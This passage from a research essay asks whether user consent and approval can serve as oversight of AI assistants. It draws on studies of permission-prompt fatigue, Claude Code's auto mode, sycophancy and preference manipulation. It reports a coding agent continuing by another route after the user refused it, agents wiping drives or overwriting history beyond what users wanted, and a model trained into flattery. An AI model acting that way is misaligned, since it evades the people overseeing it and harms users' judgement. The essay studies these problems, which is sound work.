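People heeded most malware warnings. Chrome's users ignored warnings about insecure connections, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity, about twice as often as Firefox's users did. Akhawe and Felt took the difference as a sign that warning design matters a great deal. Firefox required more clicks to continue and normally remembered a site that people had chosen to trust, whereas Chrome warned them again on each visit. Chrome's higher figure therefore includes people repeating a decision they had already made. The two browsers also had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap.

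Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people click through more than 90% of insecure-connection warnings without reading them. In this field data, neither browser's rate was that high.

Browser warnings had two advantages over most consent requests. Malware warnings were rare and usually correct, so people had little chance to learn that they could ignore them. The warnings also made the safe choice the easiest one, because the prominent button took the user away from the site. Consent dialogs usually make agreement the easiest way to continue, as Anthropic's window about training data did.

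### Agents that ask before they act

With a permission prompt, an agent asks the user to approve a single action, such as deleting a file, before carrying it out. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 used such prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents a little later and found that the agents tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to let another AI model approve actions by rules the user could barely see or influence.

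Permission prompts meet all four of Ploug and Holm's conditions for consent to become routine. The commands are hard to read, there are dozens of them, the user wants the finished work, and he expects the agent to be doing something sensible.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had been quite worried about permissions at first, but kept getting similar requests: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third interviewee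 described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. This matters because some researchers want agents to learn from a user's past answers which actions no longer need approval. An agent that learned from the man with the three-hour deadline would mistake all his hurried approvals for lasting preferences.

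The survey also contains evidence that users pay attention to some requests. About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these reports are accurate, respondents are sorting requests by risk, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. However, Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be more interested in them than most.

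Sorting by risk works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Some agents had wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. Missing or inadequate user review was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, including six of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. One example is a prompt to run setup.py, a routine step in installing Python software. Approving it also approves any code hidden in the file, which the prompt doesn't show.

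Zhong and colleagues collected cases in which something had gone wrong, so their counts can't show how often approval fails. The counts suggest, though, that inattention and poor information reinforce each other. Users who learn that reading the prompts doesn't help them have less reason to keep reading, and eventually some turn the prompts off. In the 80 reports of automatic approval, then, users who were tired of approving individual requests had given a single broad consent in advance.

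Even a firm refusal may not stop an agent from doing what the user refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with his refusals.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that people approved 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

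Neither figure alone shows whether users are paying attention. A 97% approval rate could come from users who check every prompt perfectly when 3% of the commands are bad, or from users who read nothing and press "no" by accident 3% of the time. The rate may have risen from 93% because Claude proposed fewer bad commands or because people grew used to the prompts. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which prompts people refuse.

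Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

| What one could observe | If users check each prompt | If users click through | What Anthropic reported |
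|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of ordinary prompts | High, as long as most are safe | High | 97% |
| Refusal of a planted dangerous command | High | Low | 13.6% |
| Refusal after 50 or more earlier prompts | Much the same as at the start | Lower than at the start | About 5%, down from about 17% |

If the testers approved safe commands as often as real users approve prompts, they approved 97% of safe commands and about 86% of dangerous ones. This gives an approval a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.12, which makes it very slight evidence that a command is safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about 0.9 in 1,000 of the commands that testers approve would still be dangerous. After 50 prompts the ratio falls to 1.02, the same as for the imaginary inattentive subscriber considered earlier.

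The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. The decline over a session may also be partly due to differences between people, since those who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check it calls auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of these commands. If real users caught four times that share, they would still approve almost half.

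Claude Code's users do, however, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. This suggests that people who click through commands can still give a considered answer to a question that is rarer and easier to understand. But part of the difference in rejection rates must arise because sending back a plan is an ordinary way to improve it, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many of the people who found the prompts most tiresome.

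Auto mode can also misjudge consent. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. In other cases the user had approved something similar before. An automatic reviewer can therefore treat earlier consent as consent to something new, as a company can when it reads its renewal figures. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing each action carefully.

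Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users will answer far fewer prompts as a result. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Because these questions will be rarer and will follow something unusual, the answers may be a better oversight signal than the thousands they replace. Later attempts to build prompts around an action's consequences start from the same idea.

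### Laws that add reminders, and a proposal to remove prompts

Some legislators have responded to the risks of AI by requiring more notices. A New York law in force since November 2025 covers AI companions, chatbots that simulate a continuing personal relationship. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though only once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

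These reminders aren't requests for consent. They might make later consent better informed, but only if people notice them and learn something. A New Yorker who talks to a companion every day could see the same notice 365 times a year, and that much repetition is very likely to cause habituation. A teenager in California who talks to one for two hours every evening might never see the three-hour reminder.

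The notice may also be the wrong thing to tell people. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health communication, have argued that many users already know their companion isn't human, and that some confide in it for that reason. They think a reminder could deepen a lonely person's distress. They infer this from related research, which doesn't show how often such harm occurs. But if they are right about what users know, the notice gives many of them no new information.

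Online gambling provides some evidence on reminders to take a break. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a real gambling site that displayed a message after 1,000 consecutive games. With a simple message, 0.67% of the sessions ended there. A fuller message, which told players how unusual such long sessions were and addressed common mistaken beliefs about winning, raised this to 1.39%, but nearly 99% of sessions still continued. People who have already played 1,000 games in a row may be especially hard to stop, so a chatbot's users might respond more. A company would still be unwise to treat continued use after such a reminder as a considered decision to stay.

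European policy on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, is moving towards fewer consent requests. Websites there generally need consent for cookies that aren't necessary to provide the service, so almost every site has a banner. People's answers depend heavily on the banner's design. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 40 people in which removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, though the participants' views about tracking presumably hadn't changed.

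The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would require websites to let people refuse consent with a single click. After a refusal, a site couldn't ask again for the same purpose for six months. Some low-risk uses, such as counting a site's own visitors, would no longer need consent. People could eventually set their preferences once in the browser, which would send them to websites automatically, although media companies would not have to follow them. The European Parliament and the Council can change the proposal, and must agree on a text before it can take effect.

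Fewer banners would leave people more attention for the ones that remain. A browser setting would also save them from giving the same answer hundreds of times. But it would repeat one stored decision to every site for years, so it would have the same weakness as the biobank accounts that participants set up once and forgot.

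## When the assistant shapes the user's judgement

If an assistant helped form the opinion behind a user's consent, that consent might be poor evidence about the assistant, even if she read every notice and thought hard about each request. Biobanks seldom have this problem because they rarely change what their donors believe, whereas an assistant may change a user's beliefs several times a day. The argument from consent assumes that users judge the assistant without its influence.

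The best-studied threat to that independence is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy might weaken consent by changing what users believe or, without changing their beliefs, by making them like an assistant that isn't helping them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied whether models approved of what users had done, a judgement that can't be checked against a reference work. They gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. They measured how often each model endorsed the user's action, counting only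 responses that took a clear position.

Human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of general requests for advice. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the least agreeable model exceeded this by 38 percentage points and the most agreeable by 55. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had voted against every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". Across all the material, Cheng and colleagues put the average gap between models and people at 49%, apparently in percentage points.

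They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the assistant endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

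| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after sycophantic answers | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers. They rated these answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. A company that treated willingness to return as a sign of good advice would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as in the earlier example where a yes had a likelihood ratio below 1.

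In the experiment with labels, participants who were told that a human wrote the replies trusted the writer more and rated the same replies higher than those who were told an AI wrote them, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The reminders that a chatbot is an AI, which New York and California now require, might therefore lower a user's opinion of its advice without making the advice less likely to influence her.

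Participants often described the sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their assistant was objective. Such a user may believe she has had an independent second opinion when the assistant has only repeated her own.

The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments and produced the smallest effects, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. It also had no independent judgement of who was at fault, so some participants may have been right, in which case reassurance would have been good advice. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts so that people's beliefs could change. Someone with a firm view of a serious quarrel might be harder to influence. Cheng and colleagues also caution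 that their participants were all in the United States, and that the Reddit votes may reflect the norms of one community.

### Approval compared with neutrality

The experiments compared approval with criticism. They had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Part of the difference could therefore have come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. For the neutral assistant, a second model removed approving language from the first model's answers. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic assistant were no more inclined to blame the other person and no less able to take that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues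 had asked about being right and making amends, so the two results are compatible. But criticism from the comparison assistant may account for a good part of the effect in the earlier experiments.

People still preferred the sycophantic assistant when they had a neutral alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a critical assistant, all unlabelled, and then pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

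Everyone had just tried the alternatives, so this choice was better informed than most users' choices, but nobody could have learned in a few minutes what longer use would do. In another of the experiments, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three assistants over three weeks or had no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues classed the measure as exploratory. But a user is unlikely to blame a slightly less satisfying social life on an assistant that made her feel better every time she used it.

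Approval can also fail to reflect large differences in reliability. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to create different versions of one model. The "objective" version judged claims on their merits, the default version had no special instructions, and two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

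Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Satisfaction on a five-point scale averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default. Participants also found the objective version less respectful than the other three. They rated the strongly sycophantic version about the same as the default, even though it had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure.

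These participants were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to see which version would abandon a true claim. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner. If people disliked its manner, a more tactful assistant might be both accurate and popular. Sycophancy made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions.

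The evidence that people approve of sycophantic assistants is therefore more consistent than the evidence that one conversation changes their minds. Approval alone is enough to weaken consent as an oversight signal, because if users like a flattering assistant as much as a reliable one, their renewed consent doesn't show which kind they have.

### Harms that users notice and harms they don't

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what ordinary users of Claude do and how they rate it. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. They looked for three risks:

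- **Distorted beliefs:** for example, Claude confirms a user's suspicion that her colleagues and the government are conspiring against her.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user lets Claude decide who is a good person or whether she did wrong.
- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, perhaps by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were concentrated in personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software. In the cases of distorted belief, Claude seldom invented false information. More often, it agreed emphatically with something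 the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement in the next message.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
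| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against her own values, often with regret | Well below average |

The last two rows cover users whom the conversation had probably already harmed. Users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They knew something had gone wrong, and their ratings showed it. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some of them had ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain.

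The method partly produces this gap in ratings, because the classifier identified regretted actions largely by users' expressions of regret and adopted beliefs partly by their expressions of gratitude. Regretful people naturally give low ratings and grateful people high ones. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret, but the problem for consent remains. Approval depends on whether the user has noticed a harm, and a distorted belief keeps the user from noticing that it is harmful. Asking users to renew their consent would probably miss this harm too, since someone convinced that her assistant uncovered a plot against her would see good reason to keep using it.

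Sharma and colleagues list several limitations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and they couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The data came only from Claude, and the models that classified it made some mistakes. Because they looked at each conversation separately, they would usually have missed a user who regretted her decision a week later. They also measured ratings rather than consent, although both depend on the user's opinion of the assistant.

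### How approval becomes behaviour

AI companies train on users' approval as well as measuring it, so users' opinions of an assistant influence how the next version behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this training contributed to the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal determines what the model learns to do.

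In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes, including to how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

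OpenAI had several chances to catch this before release. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

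The trial with users was a poor check because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, then judged it partly by how many it earned. A model that had learned to please people without helping them would have scored especially well. Renewal figures would have the same weakness if a company trained its assistant to increase renewals.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked the people who had spoken up. As Hirschman would have expected, complaints carried information that silent approval did not. But the flattery was blatant enough for people to notice and even mock. A model that flattered them more subtly might have kept its ratings and stayed in the product.

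Training on human preferences doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that developers use during training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Its developers had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad responses, such as deciding a moral question on the user's behalf, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of bad responses. A more carefully built preference model can apparently avoid most of the bias in raw ratings, though this one didn't correct the behaviour either.

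### Whose preferences should judge the change?

OpenAI could call the update a mistake because many users disliked it once they noticed what it was doing. A harder case is an assistant that changes people so thoroughly that they approve of the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. She would presumably renew her subscription, even though this outcome would have horrified her when she signed up.

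Carroll and colleagues express the problem mathematically. Most models of a decision-making system have states of the world s, actions a, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each step from one state to the next. They add θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as s, and the score for a step, R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), depends on the state of mind from which she judges it.

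In their simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts as a sceptic, and while he is one, he values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then values being shown one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him three conspiracy theories in a row has the following values.

| Whose judgement counts | Value of three conspiracy theories | What the assistant should do |
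|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Convert him |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Convert him |

Each row corresponds to a way of asking for consent. Agreement at sign-up records the user's judgement before she has used the assistant, renewals record her judgement at each stage, and a survey that asks whether she is glad she used the assistant records her judgement after using it. Asking repeatedly was meant to improve on asking once because the user knows more each time, but her later answers are also less independent than her agreement at sign-up, which she gave before the assistant had influenced her.

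We can't solve this by always trusting the earlier judgement. If Bob had believed conspiracy theories when he signed up, that rule would favour feeding them to him indefinitely, even if he later began to doubt them. People's first preferences can also be bad for them. Carroll and colleagues borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep pushing him to write.

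OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage tricks that people come to resent, such as clickbait. But looking further ahead also encourages influence that takes longer to work. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile only at the third step, so an assistant that looked just one step ahead would leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If she would be more satisfied on average after the change than she could ever be without it, an assistant that maximises her satisfaction at each moment will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead.

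Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and find serious flaws in all of them. The most cautious, unambiguous desirability, requires that the person, in every state of mind they could reach, prefer what the assistant does to having no assistant at all. Helping a smoker who asks to quit, and is glad afterwards that she did, would probably meet this standard, but the cases of Alice and Bob wouldn't. The rule is safe but very restrictive, because in many situations only doing nothing satisfies it. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that we know exactly what a person would want in each state of mind. Carroll and colleagues point out that real cases, where we would have to estimate this, can only be harder.

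### Persuasion and manipulation

A defender of consent can reply that all good advice changes minds. A doctor who explains a diagnosis changes what her patient wants, and we don't dismiss the patient's consent because of it. Teachers and therapists are useful largely because they change people. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and note that changing Bob's story while keeping all the numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose he dreads physiotherapy at first and values it once he has started. Few people would object to that influence. An acceptable standard of independence must therefore allow some kinds of influence and exclude others.

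The usual distinction is between rational persuasion and manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as influencing people with honest and rational arguments, so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. Manipulation influences them without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

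These definitions are hard to apply from a transcript alone. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may be good care if her vital signs suggest a health risk, and exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy her insurer. Asking the user won't settle the matter either because, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most effective manipulation works without people fully realising how or why their judgement is changing.

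A more practical test for consent is whether the assistant's influence depends on the facts. If an assistant persuades a user with good evidence, it would have persuaded her of something else had the evidence been different. Her opinion still depends on the facts, including how well the assistant serves her, so her consent remains informative even though the assistant helped to form it. Flattery breaks this connection, even if nobody intended to manipulate her, because the assistant would have reassured her whatever she had done.

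To test for this, Naveed and Fain gave each version of their model 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often it told both people that they were not at fault. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 63% of pairs, the default in 25% and the objective version in 19%. Some conflicts are nobody's fault, so the ideal rate isn't zero. But a user learns very little from being told she did nothing wrong if the assistant would usually have told the other person the same.

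She can't run this test during an ordinary conversation, because she tells only her own side. Someone else would have to run it and tell her the result. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment learned only that an AI had written the reply, which gave them no particular reason to doubt it. They might have reacted differently to a warning that the assistant sides with whoever is asking. Ibrahim and colleagues say researchers still need to test warnings of this general kind.

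## Whether users are free to refuse or leave

A user may judge her assistant independently, decide that it does her slightly more harm than good, and still renew it because leaving would be worse. She renews whenever the assistant's net harm, as she sees it, is less than what she would lose by leaving. If leaving would lose her $200 worth of work, her renewal shows only that she doesn't think the assistant makes her more than $200 worse off. A refusal is much stronger evidence, because it means she thinks the harm exceeds the benefit by more than $200.

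An assistant tends to become harder to leave as people build their work and habits around it. A user's tenth renewal can therefore be weaker evidence of approval than the first, even if they think carefully each time.

### The right to withdraw

Medical ethics tries to let people leave a study with almost no penalty. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, let a subject end an experiment only if continuing it "seems to him impossible". *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces how the right grew from there. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, lets participants withdraw at any time "without reprisal". Many participants are patients, who might otherwise fear worse treatment if they left. A 2003 UNESCO declaration went further, stating that researchers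 should handle the samples and data of people who withdraw as those people wish.

Biobanks can't fully honour a donor's wish to withdraw, because the donor's data may already be part of finished analyses. Leaving a drug trial stops the injections, but withdrawing from a biobank mostly means forbidding future uses. LifeGene, a Swedish biobank, offers three levels of withdrawal: no further contact, no further access and no further use. It keeps a few details about people who leave, partly to study why they do.

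Users of an assistant face the same limit once a company has trained a model on their chats. Unlike a donor who leaves a biobank, a user who leaves an assistant after two years also can't return to the life she had before, because she can't undo the advice she followed or instantly recover skills she stopped practising. A hospital can promise a patient that her care will continue if she leaves a trial, but the maker of an assistant can't promise a user that she will lose nothing by leaving, because she would lose the assistant itself.

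European law applies similar principles to personal data, requiring consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation says consent isn't free if a person has no genuine choice or can't refuse or withdraw "without detriment". It adds that consent is unlikely to be free where one side has much more power, as a public authority does over a citizen. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

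These rules cover consent to the use of data, not reliance on the product. Even if a company made it equally easy to turn training on and off, its users might still be unable to manage without the assistant. They may have become dependent on it, or find switching too expensive. An employer or school may require them to use it, or they may fall behind if they stop while everyone else continues.

### Wanting more and liking less

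Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, may badly want a cigarette that he will hardly enjoy.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people use AI. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Adding this vector made Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user by joking, professing emotions and showing personal interest, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They created five versions of the model by varying the vector's strength.

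Two trials randomly assigned 3,534 British adults to a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later. The main trial found these differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

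| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 11 points higher in the first conversation | The advantage shrank to 4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10 points higher on average | Fell, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher on average | Rose, faster with relationship-seeking models |
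| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional and social health | No discernible difference | Measured only at the start and end |

Over the month, people liked the relationship-seeking models less but showed more signs of wanting them. They also came to like the colder models more, so first-day ratings overstated how much they would later prefer the warm ones.

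Asking users whether they wish to renew probably measures wanting, and it also makes them think about losing the assistant. In the trial, sadness about parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. If they had been paying customers, a company might have seen strong renewals just as they were enjoying the conversations less. Kirk and colleagues didn't sell subscriptions, so this is an inference. The closest thing they observed to a decision came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% did, and their odds were about twice those of people who had had one conversation. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

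Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how each participant's ratings had changed. About 45% came to like and want the AI more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% came to like it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming.

That 23% is hard to interpret on its own, because ratings fluctuate and some people would land in the group by chance. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. That works out at roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking models and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones, so most people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with either. The effect was larger when a relationship-seeking model was combined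 with personal conversations, at one additional person for every 11.

For consent, the trial's important finding is that participants' wish to continue grew without any measurable gain in health, though a month may be too short for benefits to appear. The trial doesn't show that warm models damage people's health. Participants who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the difference was very small, and they were no worse off than people who had had a single conversation. The models on sale in 2025 were close to the strength at which the wish to continue peaked. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and placed the typical one from that year at 0.28 on a scale where 0 was the unmodified Llama model and attachment was greatest at about 0.5.

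Research on social media offers more direct evidence that people use a product more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. When they paid people to cut down for a few weeks, use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. They also gave people a tool for limiting their own future screen time, and many used it to cut down without being paid. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a tool. The researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

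That figure may not apply to assistants, since someone who opens one to fix a spreadsheet has a natural point at which to stop. But many of these participants wanted to use social media less without giving it up, which is a wish people can't express through renewals. They would have said yes if asked whether they wanted to keep their accounts.

### The cost of switching

Switching costs are hard to observe because people usually avoid them by not switching. OpenAI made some of them visible in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the older model for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied posts on X from the following week. Users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and designing prompts around them. One person, who described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called losing it without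 notice "a huge blow to business".

These users could stay with ChatGPT or switch to a competitor, but either way they had to rebuild their working methods. While GPT-4o was available, their continued use reflected both its quality and the work they would lose by leaving, so even a user who had found a slightly better model might sensibly have stayed.

Switching costs can also keep people paying for an assistant they never chose. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes companies adding AI features to services that people already use, and citing those features to justify higher prices. It asks whether customers would have kept creating files and adding contacts if they had known the price might double. Someone who renews an office suite with a new assistant in it may be paying to keep ten years of documents. The renewal will count towards the assistant's success even if they have never opened it.

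### When an employer or school insists

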